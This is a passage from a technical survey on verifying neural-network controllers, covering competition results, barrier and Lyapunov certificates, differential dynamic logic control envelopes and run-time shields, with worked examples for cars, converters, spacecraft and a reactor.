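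GoTube took part in the 2024 competition but not in the next two. It computes an enclosure that contains all runs with a chosen confidence, which was 90 percent in the competition. It verified CartPole with the full starting set in 40 seconds and the quadrotor in 8 seconds, but could verify docking only for a starting set with half the original radius. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call GoTube's results impressive but warn that comparing them with those of sound tools may not be fair.

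immrax joined in 2025. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, found slight speed-ups that year for CORA and NNV on selected benchmarks. NNV did not take part in 2026.

JuliaReach had the largest speed-ups in 2026, after its developers rewrote its Taylor-model libraries. The TORA case in which the states must stay in a box went from 232 seconds to 66, and the "less robust" double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. Part of this gain only recovered lost speed, because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed the old code, as Sasaki and colleagues explain. In 2024, the same cases took 184 seconds and 25 minutes, so over two years JuliaReach became 2.8 times faster on the first and 1.8 times faster on the second. CROWN-Reach's speed hardly changed, with its quadrotor proof taking 3,465 seconds in 2024 and 3,466 in 2026.

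CORA could not verify the standard navigation controller in 2024, but by 2026 it could verify it by repeatedly splitting the set of states.

### How much the suite measures

The cruise-control benchmark is now so easy that it no longer distinguishes between the tools. All five tools verified it in 2024 and all four did in 2026, none taking much more than three seconds. It is still useful as a first test for a new tool, but passing it is weak evidence that the tool can handle a harder loop.

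The results also depend on how the tools were tuned. CORA's developers tuned its parameters for every benchmark. JuliaReach's developers set its error tolerance to 10⁻⁹ for the pendulums and 0.5 for docking, and divided the unicycle's starting set into 3 parts along one variable and 7 along another. A sound tool's proof is valid however its settings were chosen. But these results come from developers using their own tools on problems they know well, and the published times don't include the work of finding the settings, so an engineer with a new controller should expect to do worse.

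It is unclear how much worse the tools perform without tuning. In the discrete-time tests by Akinwande and colleagues, CROWN-Reach verified only one of the eight true specifications, although it had verified the continuous versions of seven of them in the competition. But the discrete-time tests used a modified version of its source code, so the failures may have little to do with tuning. A fairer test would use unseen benchmarks and forbid tuning. In 2024 the organisers said they would like to add an "out of the box" comparison of this kind, but the 2026 results do not include one.

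The organisers say they keep the suite stable because several benchmarks remain open and because a fixed suite lets the community track progress from year to year. The second reason is good, since the changes in JuliaReach's speed would be hard to see if the problems had changed too. The first is less convincing, because so few cases are still open and developers who work on the same problems every year may improve their tools mainly for those problems. Sasaki and colleagues themselves say that larger networks, richer plants and more demanding specifications would help drive further development. They also suggest a standard file format, which would make it easier to enter new tools.

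In 2024 the organisers also planned to add plants modelled as hybrid automata, which they expected to be very hard for current tools. The 2026 suite still has none, so it does not test the switching that makes a DC-DC converter hard to verify. The suite's longest run, 500 decisions in CartPole, would cover only a moment of a fast converter's operation.

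## Certificates that prove safety for unlimited time

A set of safe states is an invariant if every state in it is still in the set after one control period. A loop that starts in an invariant stays safe forever, so checking a single period is enough to prove safety for unlimited time. For example, the interval [−1, 2] is an invariant of the loop x_next = x − 0.5 ReLU(x).

A proof based on an invariant set avoids the errors that build up in reachability analysis. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of an automated drug delivery system, describes closed-loop reachability tools as limited to finite horizons because of these errors. But the starting set is often not invariant, so the proof requires finding a larger invariant set that contains it.

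### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate describes an invariant with a function B of the state. For a plant that moves continuously, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, give three conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state.
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state.
- Wherever B(x) = 0, B falls along the motion.

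A run starts where B is zero or less. For it to become unsafe, B would have to rise through zero, which the third condition rules out. The rate at which B changes can be computed directly from the plant's equations without solving them.

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at distance d and speed v, and a network sets its acceleration a. Choose a braking rate b and let

B = v²/(2b) − d.

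The first term is the distance the car needs to stop when it brakes at b, so B ≤ 0 means that it can still stop in time. Since d' = −v and v' = a,

B' = v(1 + a/b).

For a moving car, this is negative exactly when a < −b. The third condition therefore requires the network to brake harder than b wherever the stopping distance equals the remaining distance, and requires nothing in other states.

The condition fails in one harmless state, where the car has stopped right at the obstacle and B' is zero. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that allows this state. It takes h = −B as the safety margin and requires h' ≥ −αh throughout the safe region for some positive constant α, so the margin may shrink, but only slowly when it is small. With α = 1 per second and b = 4 m/s², a car at 10 m/s may coast only while h is at least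 10 metres, which means at least 22.5 metres from the obstacle.

Both versions assume that the controller reacts continuously. For a controller that updates its output once per period, the third condition instead requires that if B(x) ≤ 0 at one reading, then B(x) ≤ 0 at the next. The verifier must also check the motion between readings.

### Why stability is a different claim

A Lyapunov function V is zero at a target state, positive everywhere else, and falls along every run. In the discrete-time form that Li and colleagues use,

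V(x_next) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x)

for some κ between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.1, V drops below 1 percent of its starting value within 44 steps. The states from which every run converges to the target form the region of attraction.

Neither convergence nor safety implies the other. The loop x_next = x − 0.5 ReLU(x) never leaves [−1, 2], but a run that starts at −0.5 stays there and so never approaches zero. The loop x_next = −0.9x converges to zero, and V = x² falls by 19 percent per step. But a run from x = 1 reaches −0.9 in one step, which is a violation if the state must stay above −0.5.

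A Lyapunov function V can still prove safety if, for some level ρ, the set where V ≤ ρ contains all starting states and no unsafe ones. V never increases along a run, so no run leaves that set.

### A converter that never comes to rest

The boost converter's target state is 15 volts and, with a load of 30 ohms, 0.75 amperes. The circuit's state can only circle around this target, so a certificate that requires convergence to a point is unsuitable.

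The stored energy suggests a better one. Let p = i − 0.75 and q = v − 15 be the deviations of current and voltage, and let V = ½Lp² + ½Cq². The converter's equations then give

switch closed: V' = (2/3)(15p − 0.75q) − q²/30

switch open: V' = −(1/3)(15p − 0.75q) − q²/30

V falls with the switch open if 15p is larger than 0.75q, and with the switch closed if it is smaller. Away from the target, at least one switch position therefore reduces V, and a controller that could switch infinitely fast would bring the converter to the target exactly. A real controller holds each switch position for a control period. With a capacitor of 20 microfarads, closing the switch at the target for 10 microseconds lowers the voltage by a quarter of a volt, which raises V above zero.

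Li and colleagues present a theorem that suits this behaviour. It uses two levels, c₁ < c₂, and requires V to fall only where it lies between them. Every run that starts with V ≤ c₂ then reaches the set where V ≤ c₁ in finite time and stays there. For the converter, c₁ must be large enough for this set to contain the ripple and small enough to keep the output between 14.5 and 15.5 volts. Ripple grows as the controller switches less often, so below some switching frequency no suitable c₁ exists.

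The theorem assumes continuous control. A sampled controller could let the converter's state leave the smaller set within one period, so the verifier has to rule that out separately.

Disturbances also enlarge the region in which a loop settles. If they add at most ν to V at each step while the controller removes at least a fraction κ of V, then V can settle as high as ν/κ. The tutorial by Li and colleagues includes a condition of this form, which a verifier can check for all disturbances within given limits.

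### The training loop and the docking spacecraft

For the car and the converter, physics suggests a suitable function. Where it doesn't, engineers can train a second network to serve as the certificate. The usual method is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

1. Train the certificate network on sampled states, with a loss that measures how badly it violates the conditions. The controller can be trained at the same time.
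2. Ask a network verifier whether any state in the whole region violates a condition.
3. If the verifier finds one, add it and some nearby states to the samples, then retrain.
4. Stop when the verifier proves that no violation exists.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) says it is unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier, but notes that this works on many different problems. The guarantee comes entirely from the verifier's final check, so it doesn't matter how the candidate certificate was found.

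*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) applied this loop to a spacecraft that has to dock without exceeding a speed limit that depends on distance. Docking took at least 50 steps on average for all the controllers they tried, too many to analyse by joining one copy of the network per step. Checking a certificate requires analysing only one step. The certificate's value must be at most β at the starting states and at least α, a larger number, at the unsafe ones. Wherever the value is at most β and the spacecraft has not yet docked, it must fall by at least ε per step. The spacecraft therefore avoids the unsafe states and eventually docks.

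With this method alone, only one trial produced a proof within 12 hours, and only for the smallest starting region. Mandal and colleagues then fixed the certificate's values in the docking zone and at the unsafe states, so the network had to learn values only for the states in between. With this change, all five trials succeeded for starting positions up to 2 metres from the target in each coordinate, two of five succeeded for 3 metres, and none succeeded for 4 metres.

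Chaining certificates together extended the guarantee to a larger set of starting positions. The first controller docks from a small region, the second steers from a larger region into the first one's certified set, and so on. Five stages covered starting positions up to 11 metres away in each coordinate. The total time was between 5.7 and 9.1 hours, counting only the fastest trial for each of the earlier stages.

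The unsolved docking benchmark in ARCH-COMP is harder, with a start about 100 metres away and a much larger network than the two layers of 20 neurons that Mandal and colleagues used. To make the proof easier, they also replaced the smooth activation functions with ReLUs, removed two nonlinear inputs and changed the reward to discourage spiral paths. Designing a controller for verification is sensible, but we can infer little from their result about controllers trained without a proof in mind.

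"Eventually" can also mean a long time. Their ε is 10⁻⁷, so if the certificate falls by 1 in total, the proof allows up to ten million steps.

### Turning the conditions into bounds

In the reachability comparison by Wang and colleagues, the verifier α,β-CROWN analysed only the network. For certificates, Li and colleagues put the controller, the plant and the certificate into a single computation graph, a network of elementary operations such as additions, products and ReLUs. For a Lyapunov function, the graph's output is

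F(x) = V(x) − V(x_next),

and the verifier has to prove that F is positive throughout a region. It computes a linear lower bound on F and tightens it by branch and bound.

The small loop shows why splitting helps, even with plain intervals. With V = x² and x between 1 and 2, where x_next = 0.5x, V(x) is at least 1 and V(x_next) is at most 1. The lower bound on F is therefore zero, which is not enough for a proof. Splitting the interval at 1.5 gives lower bounds of about 0.44 on the left half and 1.25 on the right, and because both are positive, the proof is complete. On a graphics processor, α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of such pieces at once.

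The verifier accepts only boxes as regions, whereas the set where V ≤ ρ is usually curved. Requiring V to fall throughout a surrounding box is too strict, because the corners may lie outside the region of attraction. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition so that every state in the box must meet at least one of two requirements:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so the state lies outside the set and doesn't matter.
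- V falls by the required fraction, and the next state is still in the box.

In continuous time, V must be decreasing, above c₂ or below c₁ at each point in the box. On the faces of the box, the motion must not point outward unless V is above c₂. The rate of change of V depends on its gradient, so the software adds nodes to the graph to compute the gradient and bounds them as well.

The tutorial's discrete-time example is a two-variable system, checked on the box from −2 to 2 in each variable with κ = 0.1. Another example, in continuous time, applies the two-level condition to the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard two-variable test system. Both checks need special treatment very close to the target, where V and its rate of change approach zero and even slightly loose bounds would make the check fail. The discrete-time check allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁶, and the continuous-time check leaves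 out states where V is below c₁.

α,β-CROWN searches for a counterexample by gradient descent before it computes any bounds. A counterexample shows only that this V fails at that state. The loop may still be safe, and another V may prove that it is.

### Training on the bounds themselves

A certificate can meet its conditions at every sampled state and still be hard to verify. Li and colleagues note that the counterexample loop often needs a specially prepared starting network and may end with one that is hard to verify. Training can instead increase the lower bound on F directly, because the bound is a differentiable function of the network's weights. For a two-dimensional quadrotor model, this certified training produced a network that was five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

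Kranzlmüller and colleagues drop the separate check. In each round of training, their program bounds the values of the certificate B over the whole starting set and the whole unsafe set. It also encloses the states where B = 0 and bounds B's rate of change there. The loss adds up the amounts by which these bounds violate the certificate's conditions, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid.

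Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested the method on 13 systems with two to nine state variables. It found a certificate in all ten trials for every system, with average times ranging from 0.5 to 19 seconds. FOSSIL, a tool based on the counterexample loop, succeeded in seven of ten trials on a six-variable system and eight of ten on an eight-variable one. On the eight-variable system it took 48 seconds on average, compared with 1 second for the new method. Kranzlmüller and colleagues call FOSSIL "consistently slower", but in their tests it was faster on four of the 13 systems, including one that took it 0.1 seconds and the new method 19. None of the systems contains a learned controller, so the results don't show how well the method works with a second network in the loop.

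*Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) similarly reports that training on bounds produced certificates for systems with random disturbances and three to five variables, while an earlier method that trained first and verified afterwards found none.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) shows how to certify much larger systems if they are monotone, meaning that raising any state variable or input never lowers a later state. If "unsafe" means that some quantity is too high, the top corner of a box of states is its worst case. Checking a few corners can then cover the whole box, so the number of simulations need not grow exponentially with the number of variables. Alavi and colleagues certified a traffic network with 1,000 variables in 9 minutes and a network of oscillators with 13,659 variables in 13 minutes. On a simpler family of systems,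 two general methods succeeded with two variables but failed to finish within 12 hours with three.

Neither a converter nor a following car is monotone. When the converter's switch is open, a higher current raises the voltage, but a higher voltage lowers the current. A larger gap makes the following car speed up, which shrinks the gap. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but their large examples don't test how tight the resulting proofs would be for feedback loops like these.

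### Failed searches, small regions and timid controllers

Alavi and colleagues state as a theorem that every safe discrete-time system has a barrier certificate. The simplest is a function B that is 0 at every reachable state and 1 everywhere else. But writing down B requires already knowing the reachable states, and a network with continuous output cannot jump from 0 to 1. An algorithm that could always find a computer-checkable certificate would also contradict Schilling and Zimmermann's undecidability result. A failed search for a certificate is therefore not evidence that the loop is unsafe.

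Success can depend on the choice of certificate network. On one system with nonpolynomial equations, Kranzlmüller and colleagues never succeeded with a single linear layer. A network with three linear layers succeeded in nine of ten trials at one setting for splitting the state space, but in none at two coarser settings. On a four-variable linear system, however, the single layer always succeeded, while the three-layer network succeeded in only 30 to 50 percent of trials.

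A valid certificate may still cover few states. Its value has to decrease only from states where it is at most β, so training can reduce the loss by assigning values above β to as many states as possible, a problem Mandal and colleagues describe. Requiring values of at most β at all starting states prevents this, but only if the training data include enough of those states, so they used the verifier to find some and added them to the data. Their loss has no term that favors certifying more states outside the starting region.

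Training the controller together with its certificate can also make the controller too cautious. In the car example, a network that brakes at only 2 m/s² can satisfy the conditions with b = 2, but at 20 m/s the car must stay at least 100 metres from the obstacle. With b = 4 it could come as close as 50 metres, but the network would have to brake harder at exactly the right moments. If the loss contains only violations of the conditions, it does not favour the second controller.

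The spacecraft controllers faced the same risk. Mandal and colleagues first trained a controller with an ordinary docking reward, but the loss in the later joint training contained only the certificate's conditions. The requirement to dock eventually rules out a controller that never moves, but with ε at 10⁻⁷ it barely penalises a slow one. Engineers can keep the original reward in the loss, but must then balance it against the conditions. They also need to measure the controller's performance again after certification.

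## Deriving network safety from a logical proof about the plant

A certificate trained together with a controller may become invalid when the controller changes. An engineer can instead prove which actions are safe in each state of the plant, without considering the network, and then check that the network outputs only those actions. The proof requires a language for claims about programs that control physical processes, such as differential dynamic logic (dL).

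### Reading one formula aloud

Suppose a car is closing in on a car ahead that drives at constant speed. Let d be the gap, w the closing speed, a the follower's acceleration relative to the car ahead, and b the braking rate it can always achieve. A safety claim in dL looks like this:

d ≥ w²/(2b) → [(control; drive)\*] d ≥ 0

Read aloud, it is: "If the gap is at least w²/(2b), then after every run of *control* followed by *drive*, repeated any number of times, the gap is at least zero." The square brackets stand for "after every run" and the star for "repeated any number of times". *Control* and *drive* are short programs:

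control: a := \*; ?(a is allowed in this state)

drive: t := 0; {d' = −w, w' = a, t' = 1 & t ≤ T}

The command `a := *` assigns an arbitrary value to `a`, and the question mark discards the run if the test after it fails. *Drive* resets a clock and then follows the differential equations for any length of time up to the control period T. A run may end at any moment, so a property that holds at the end of every run holds at every moment of a trip of any length.

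If the test rejected every action, all runs would be discarded and the formula would be true even for a controller that cannot do anything. The engineer therefore also has to show that at least one action always passes the test. For this car, that action is full braking.

The test defines the control envelope, the set of actions that the proof allows in each state. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) recommends making the envelope as wide as possible, because one proof then covers every controller that stays inside it.

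### The envelope for a following car

If the follower brakes at once, it needs a gap of w²/(2b) to lose its closing speed. At w = 10 m/s and b = 5 m/s², that is 10 metres.

Now suppose it first accelerates at a rate A for one control period. During that time the gap shrinks by wT + AT²/2, and the closing speed rises to w + AT. Braking from the new speed takes another (w + AT)²/(2b). Accelerating is therefore allowed only if

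d ≥ wT + AT²/2 + (w + AT)²/(2b).

With A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 seconds, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.01 + 10.404, or about 11.41 metres. Replacing A with other accelerations gives the rest of the envelope at this closing speed:

| Gap | Allowed relative acceleration |
|---|---|
| Under 10 m | None is safe |
| 10 m | −5 m/s² only |
| 10.5 m | −5 to about −2.5 m/s² |
| 11 m | −5 to 0 m/s² |
| 11.42 m or more | −5 to 2 m/s² |

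After any allowed action, the gap at the next reading is at least the stopping distance for the new speed, so d ≥ w²/(2b) holds again and full braking is still available. This condition is the same invariant that the barrier function described for the car and the stationary obstacle, but now for a controller that acts once per period. If the follower brakes gently and stops closing in partway through a period, the gap is smallest between two readings, so an extra test must check that it is positive there too.

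*CESAR* (2023), which presents a way to compute envelopes automatically, uses the example of a train that must stop before a given point. Braking is always safe for the train too, but accelerating is safe only if enough distance remains. A boost converter has no always-safe action like full braking, so its proof would have to show that after every allowed step at least one switch position is still safe.

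### From the envelope to the network

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, introduce a method called VerSAILLE that carries the guarantee over to a trained network:

1. Prove the envelope safe in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for dL, or take a published proof.
2. Use a technique called ModelPlex to turn the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the next command. For the car, this is essentially the inequality above. It contains no programs or differential equations.
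3. Ask a network verifier whether the network gives a command that breaks the formula in any state inside the invariant.
4. If no such state exists, the loop is safe for unlimited time.

The last step is valid because the network is then one of the controllers that the envelope proof already covers. As with a certificate, the verifier only has to analyse a single decision. The check is limited to states inside the invariant because every network would fail outside it. For example, no command can prevent a crash when the gap is 5 metres and the closing speed is 10 m/s.

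The theorem prover never has to analyse the network's weights. Mitsch explains in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning* that including a network verbatim in the model typically makes a proof for unlimited time infeasible.

### Arithmetic that network verifiers cannot handle

Ordinary network verifiers accept only linear constraints in a standard form. The car's formula contains (w + aT)², which includes the square of an input and the product of an input and the output. It also combines its conditions with nested "and"s and "or"s. Teuber and colleagues therefore built a second method, Mosaic, which breaks such a formula into problems that an ordinary verifier can solve.

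Mosaic first adds linear approximations of the curved conditions. In one example, the closing speed w ranges up to 100 and b is 100. The condition d ≥ w²/(2b) is certain to hold if d is at least 50 for speeds above 50, or at least 12.5 for lower speeds. These limits can be much stricter than the true condition, which requires d to be only 18 at a speed of 60. A verifier that relies on the approximation may therefore report a violation where there is none.

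Mosaic then checks each reported violation exactly. The verifier returns a region of states in which no ReLU neuron switches, so the network is linear there. An exact solver for nonlinear arithmetic therefore needs to handle only the car's two inputs, gap and relative speed, however many neurons the network has.

Writing out every combination of the formula's nested "and"s and "or"s can produce an enormous list. Mosaic divides the input space into non-overlapping tiles and combines all the output conditions for each tile into one question. This reduces the cruise-control formula's roughly 2,400 combinations to 20 questions. For one network in an aircraft study, it reduces up to 39 trillion combinations to 19,000 questions.

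For ReLU networks, Mosaic is sound and complete, although its run time is exponential in the worst case. Teuber and colleagues tested six general-purpose solvers on two cruise-control networks with 256 neurons each. None reached a result for either network, and three were still running after 12 hours. The tool that implements Mosaic took 87 seconds for one network and 124 seconds for the other.

### The cruise-control study

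Teuber and colleagues trained their networks with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. The smaller network has two layers of 64 ReLU neurons and the larger one has four. They verified the networks for gaps up to 100 and relative speeds between −200 and 200, with a control period of 0.1 and a limit of 100 on both braking and acceleration. The run times in seconds depended on how finely they approximated the curved conditions:

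| Network | No approximation | Coarse | Medium | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 65 | 47 | 53 | 92 |
| Large | 228 | 87 | 300 | 139 |
| Large, retrained | 277 | 124 | 70 | 102 |

A finer approximation removes some false alarms but creates more questions, so it does not always save time.

The large network failed on about 3 percent of its inputs. Teuber and colleagues give run times for the small network but don't report separately whether it passed. One simulated crash follows from a wrong decision at a gap of about 5 and a closing speed of about 25. The car would have needed a gap of 3.1 to stop if it had braked at once. Holding the speed for a single period reduces the gap to 2.5, which is too short for the car to stop.

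Teuber and colleagues then retrained the large network twice, starting about 13 percent of the training runs in regions where it had failed. The retrained network was safe everywhere except when the gap was below 0.08 and either closing at up to 2 or widening at up to 0.1. A simple backup controller that brakes can cover this region.

The equations contain no physical constants, so we can choose the unit of time. In metres and seconds, a braking rate of 100 is ten times the acceleration of gravity, which looks odd for a car. If one unit of time is 4.47 seconds instead, the braking rate is a realistic 5 m/s², the control period is 0.45 seconds and the relative speeds go up to 45 m/s. The region that retraining left unsafe then consists of gaps under 8 centimetres at closing speeds up to 0.45 m/s.

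The guarantee also holds only when the car ahead drives at constant speed, which makes the problem much easier. The proof excludes runs that leave the verified range, so it no longer applies once the gap exceeds 100. It applies again only if the cars return to that range in a state that satisfies the invariant.

For comparison, Teuber and colleagues ran four reachability tools on 0.009 percent of the state space. NNV took 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds, a single control period. CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR returned "unknown". CORA and JuliaReach prove the ARCH-COMP cruise controller safe in a few seconds, so these results are little guide to the tools' general ability, but they suggest that the tools are poorly suited to proving safety from every state from which the system can still be kept safe. Teuber and colleagues also tried to use NNV to check that no run leaves the invariant.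 NNV cannot handle the invariant's curved edge, so they had to leave out the states near it, where mistakes are most likely. With one setting, the original, unsafe network passed this check.

The aircraft study used a safe envelope for collision avoidance that Jeannin and colleagues had already published. Teuber and colleagues used it to check eight networks, one for each previous advisory and each with 270 neurons, in encounters with another aircraft in level flight. Two networks passed and six failed, with each check taking between 17 minutes and five and a half hours. In one failure, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb, and the aircraft come too close six seconds later.

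### When the car ahead may brake

If the car ahead can brake at any moment, the safe gap depends on where each car would stop. Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s, the follower's guaranteed braking is 5 m/s², and the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s². The follower needs 90 metres to stop, while the car ahead can stop in 56.25, so the gap must be more than 33.75 metres even if the follower reacts instantly. The constant-speed envelope would allow any gap in this case, because the closing speed is zero.

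Prebet and colleagues proved an envelope of this kind for highway driving that also allows the follower's reaction time and braking force to vary within limits. They then trained a network in a standard highway simulator and checked it with a verifier for the two-car case. After 3.6 hours, the verifier had found 14,917 regions with unsafe decisions. Simulations from those regions produced 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which the network could have avoided by braking.

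The simulator's front cars rarely brake hard, so Prebet and colleagues trained a second network in simulations where they often do. They also started 80 percent of the training runs inside the invariant and reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons. The new network completed 1,000 test runs behind a braking car without a crash. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations started in those regions produced more than 4,800 crashes in ordinary traffic. The simulator's coarse time steps caused a small fraction of these crashes, and the network caused nearly all the others.

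Neither network passed, so the proof was mainly useful here for finding faults that testing had missed. A monitor can also use the formula to check commands while the car is driving. In 1,000 simulated runs behind a braking car, the first network crashed 996 times without the monitor and never crashed when the monitor replaced unsafe commands with braking.

### Learning unknown parameters while driving

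An envelope depends on quantities such as the braking rate. An engineer who knows only that the brakes may be weak has to design the envelope as if they are, which makes the controller too cautious. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lets the envelope widen as the controller learns more about the plant.

One of their examples is a train whose actual acceleration is θu + φ, where u is the command and θ and φ are unknown. The proof does not use their true values. It uses bounds on them, and it holds for any bounds that are correct. If the strongest braking command is −B, the train is certain to brake at a rate of at least

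(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ).

Suppose B is 5 m/s² and the initial bounds are that θ is at least 0.6 and φ at most 0.5. Braking is then guaranteed to be at least 2.5 m/s², so the controller must allow 20 metres to stop from 10 m/s. Once measurements have tightened the bounds to 0.9 and 0.1, the guaranteed braking rises to 4.4 m/s² and the distance falls to 11.4 metres. The expert proves the envelope only once, because the running system can insert the new bounds without changing the proof.

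The measurements are noisy, so the bounds need a statistical argument. Subtracting one measurement from another cancels φ. If commands of 1 and −3 m/s² produce measured accelerations of 0.9 and −2.9, the estimate of θ is 3.8/4 = 0.95. With a noise level of 0.1 m/s² per measurement, the estimate's typical error is about 0.035, and combining many pairs reduces it further. The expert specifies which calculations of this kind the system may use and proves each one valid. A bound can still be wrong by chance, so the overall guarantee limits the probability of a violation, unlike VerSAILLE's guarantee. Feng and colleagues also let the system learn when to use its limited "safety budget" for new estimates.

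They require that tighter bounds never make the invariant stricter. Otherwise, a state that counted as safe when the controller entered it could count as unsafe after a new measurement.

The unknown quantity can also vary from place to place, as the slope of the track does. If its effect on the train's acceleration changes by at most 0.001 m/s² per metre, an upper bound of 0.1 m/s² at one point gives a bound of 0.15 m/s² fifty metres further on. The bound keeps loosening as the train moves, until another good measurement tightens it.

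### The cost of the proof and its reuse

The main drawback of these methods is the amount of expert time they take. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) calls interactive proving a bottleneck. A human expert took three days to prove one of its case studies, a coolant system for a nuclear power plant.

Retraining, however, requires no further work from the expert, because the envelope stays the same and only the network check has to run again. This took about one to two minutes for the retrained cruise controller when Teuber and colleagues used linear approximations. Because the envelope is written in symbols, it also remains valid when the brakes change, and only the check has to be repeated with the new value of b. A change in the plant's behaviour can require a new proof, as it does when the car ahead may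 brake.

Mitsch describes another way to reuse the proof, as part of the reward during training. The formula can measure how far a command lies inside or outside the envelope. A policy can then lose reward as soon as it gives a command that makes a crash unavoidable, before the crash happens.

Three days of expert work on a proof are hard to justify for a single network and a five-second horizon, when CLIPPER can verify a discrete-time cruise controller in half a second. The proof is worth the effort if the guarantee must hold for the whole trip or if the engineers expect to retrain the network many times.

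Language models may make the first proof easier to produce. Kabra and colleagues had GPT-5 propose proof scripts, which KeYmaera X checked. After each failure, the model summarised what had gone wrong and tried again. It proved all five of their case studies within a budget of 24 dollars each, while KeYmaera X's own automation proved none. The coolant proof took 47 minutes and about 7 dollars. A related procedure computed verified envelopes for four of the five. None of the case studies contains a neural network, but VerSAILLE does not need one for the first proof.

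The theorem prover checks every script, so a wrong guess by the language model cannot produce a false proof. But the prover cannot check whether the model of the plant is correct. If an engineer specifies that the car ahead drives at constant speed, the proof will succeed, and the envelope will allow the follower to drive at 30 m/s right behind another car.

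## Shields that block unsafe actions at run time

Prebet and colleagues' first network failed verification, but it did not crash in simulation once a monitor replaced its unsafe commands with braking. The monitor acted as a shield between the network and the plant. Any proof covers the shield and the plant model, so the network itself does not need to be verified. The network can be as large as the hardware allows, and retraining it does not invalidate the proof.

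*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought shields to reinforcement learning. Its running example is a 100-litre hot-water tank that must never overflow or run dry. The controller opens or closes an inlet valve, which must then keep its setting for at least three seconds. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and the outflow is between 0 and 1 litre per second. Opening the valve can therefore add 6 litres before the controller may close it again, so the shield forbids opening it above 93 litres. Closing it can lower the level by 3 litres, so when the tank is almost empty the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres. The shield's model does not include heating, and between these limits the learner is free to look for the cheapest way to keep the water warm.

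Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield interferes as little as possible. It forbids an action only if some behaviour consistent with the model could then lead to a violation. The guarantee no longer holds once the plant does something the model excludes, for example if the inlet delivers 3 litres per second.

### A shield on five cells

Consider a chemical reactor that heats itself. Let x be its temperature above that of the surroundings, in tens of degrees. In each control period the reaction raises x by half, and a cooler, if it is on, takes off 1:

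cooler off: x_next = 1.5x

cooler on: x_next = 1.5x − 1, or 0 if that is negative

The reactor must stay below x = 4. Cooling uses energy, so a policy trained to save energy will cool as little as it can.

To build a shield, we first divide the states into cells, here of width 1, with everything from 4 upward in a single unsafe cell. Then we work out which cells each action can lead to. In cell 3, x lies between 2 and 3. If the cooler is on, the next value lies between 2 and 3.5, which is in cell 3 or cell 4.

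| Cell | Range of x | Cooler off leads to | Cooler on leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 to 2 | 2 or 3 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 2 to 3 | 4 or 5 | 3 or 4 |
| 4 | 3 to 4 | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 4 and above | unsafe | unsafe |

We now treat the table as a game between the controller and its environment. The controller chooses an action, and the environment chooses which of the listed cells comes next. A cell is safe if the controller, starting there, can avoid cell 5 forever, whatever the environment chooses.

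To find the safe cells, we delete the others one at a time, starting with cell 5. Both actions in cell 4 can lead to cell 5, so we delete cell 4. Both actions in cell 3 can lead to cell 4, so we delete cell 3 too. We keep cell 2 because the cooler leads from there only to cells 1 and 2, and we keep cell 1 because neither action there can lead to a deleted cell. Cells 1 and 2 are therefore safe.

Brorholt and colleagues write this procedure as a fixed-point formula. Let S₀ be the cells that contain no unsafe state, and let C –a→ C′ mean that action a can lead from cell C to cell C′. The safe cells are the largest set S with

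S = S₀ ∩ {C : for some action a, every C′ with C –a→ C′ is in S}.

The word "largest" matters because the empty set satisfies the formula too. Each round of deletion removes at least one cell or ends the search, so the search always finishes. The shield is then the most permissive safe strategy, which allows every action that cannot leave S:

ν(C) = {a : every C′ with C –a→ C′ is in S}.

In cell 1 the policy may do as it likes, and in cell 2 it has to cool.

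If the table of transitions is complete, this strategy keeps the real reactor safe indefinitely from any start in cells 1 and 2. It is also more cautious than necessary. The equations allow the cooler to be off while 1.5x is at most 2, or up to x = 1.33, but the shield requires cooling from x = 1 upward. The shield is stricter because, when the game enters a cell, the opponent may continue from any point in it, even one that the real reactor cannot have reached.

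This effect grows with cell size. With cells of width 3, the first cell runs from 0 to 3, and cooling from it can lead to values as high as 3.5, which lie in the next cell, where some states are unsafe. The procedure deletes both cells and reports that no shield exists, although every starting value up to x = 2 is safe.

The method's definitions limit it in two ways. First, it needs a finite list of actions, so an engineer has to replace a continuous command, such as an acceleration, with a few fixed values. Second, Brorholt and colleagues define a safe run by its states at the moments when the controller acts, so a violation between two of those moments counts only if it is still visible in the state at the next one. This holds in the ball game, because a ball that has come to rest stays at rest.

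### Finding the transitions by simulation

The reactor's table takes a minute to fill in, but when a plant has nonlinear equations and jumps, each entry is a separate reachability problem. A sound reachability tool can over-approximate the entries, though it has to run for every combination of cell and action.

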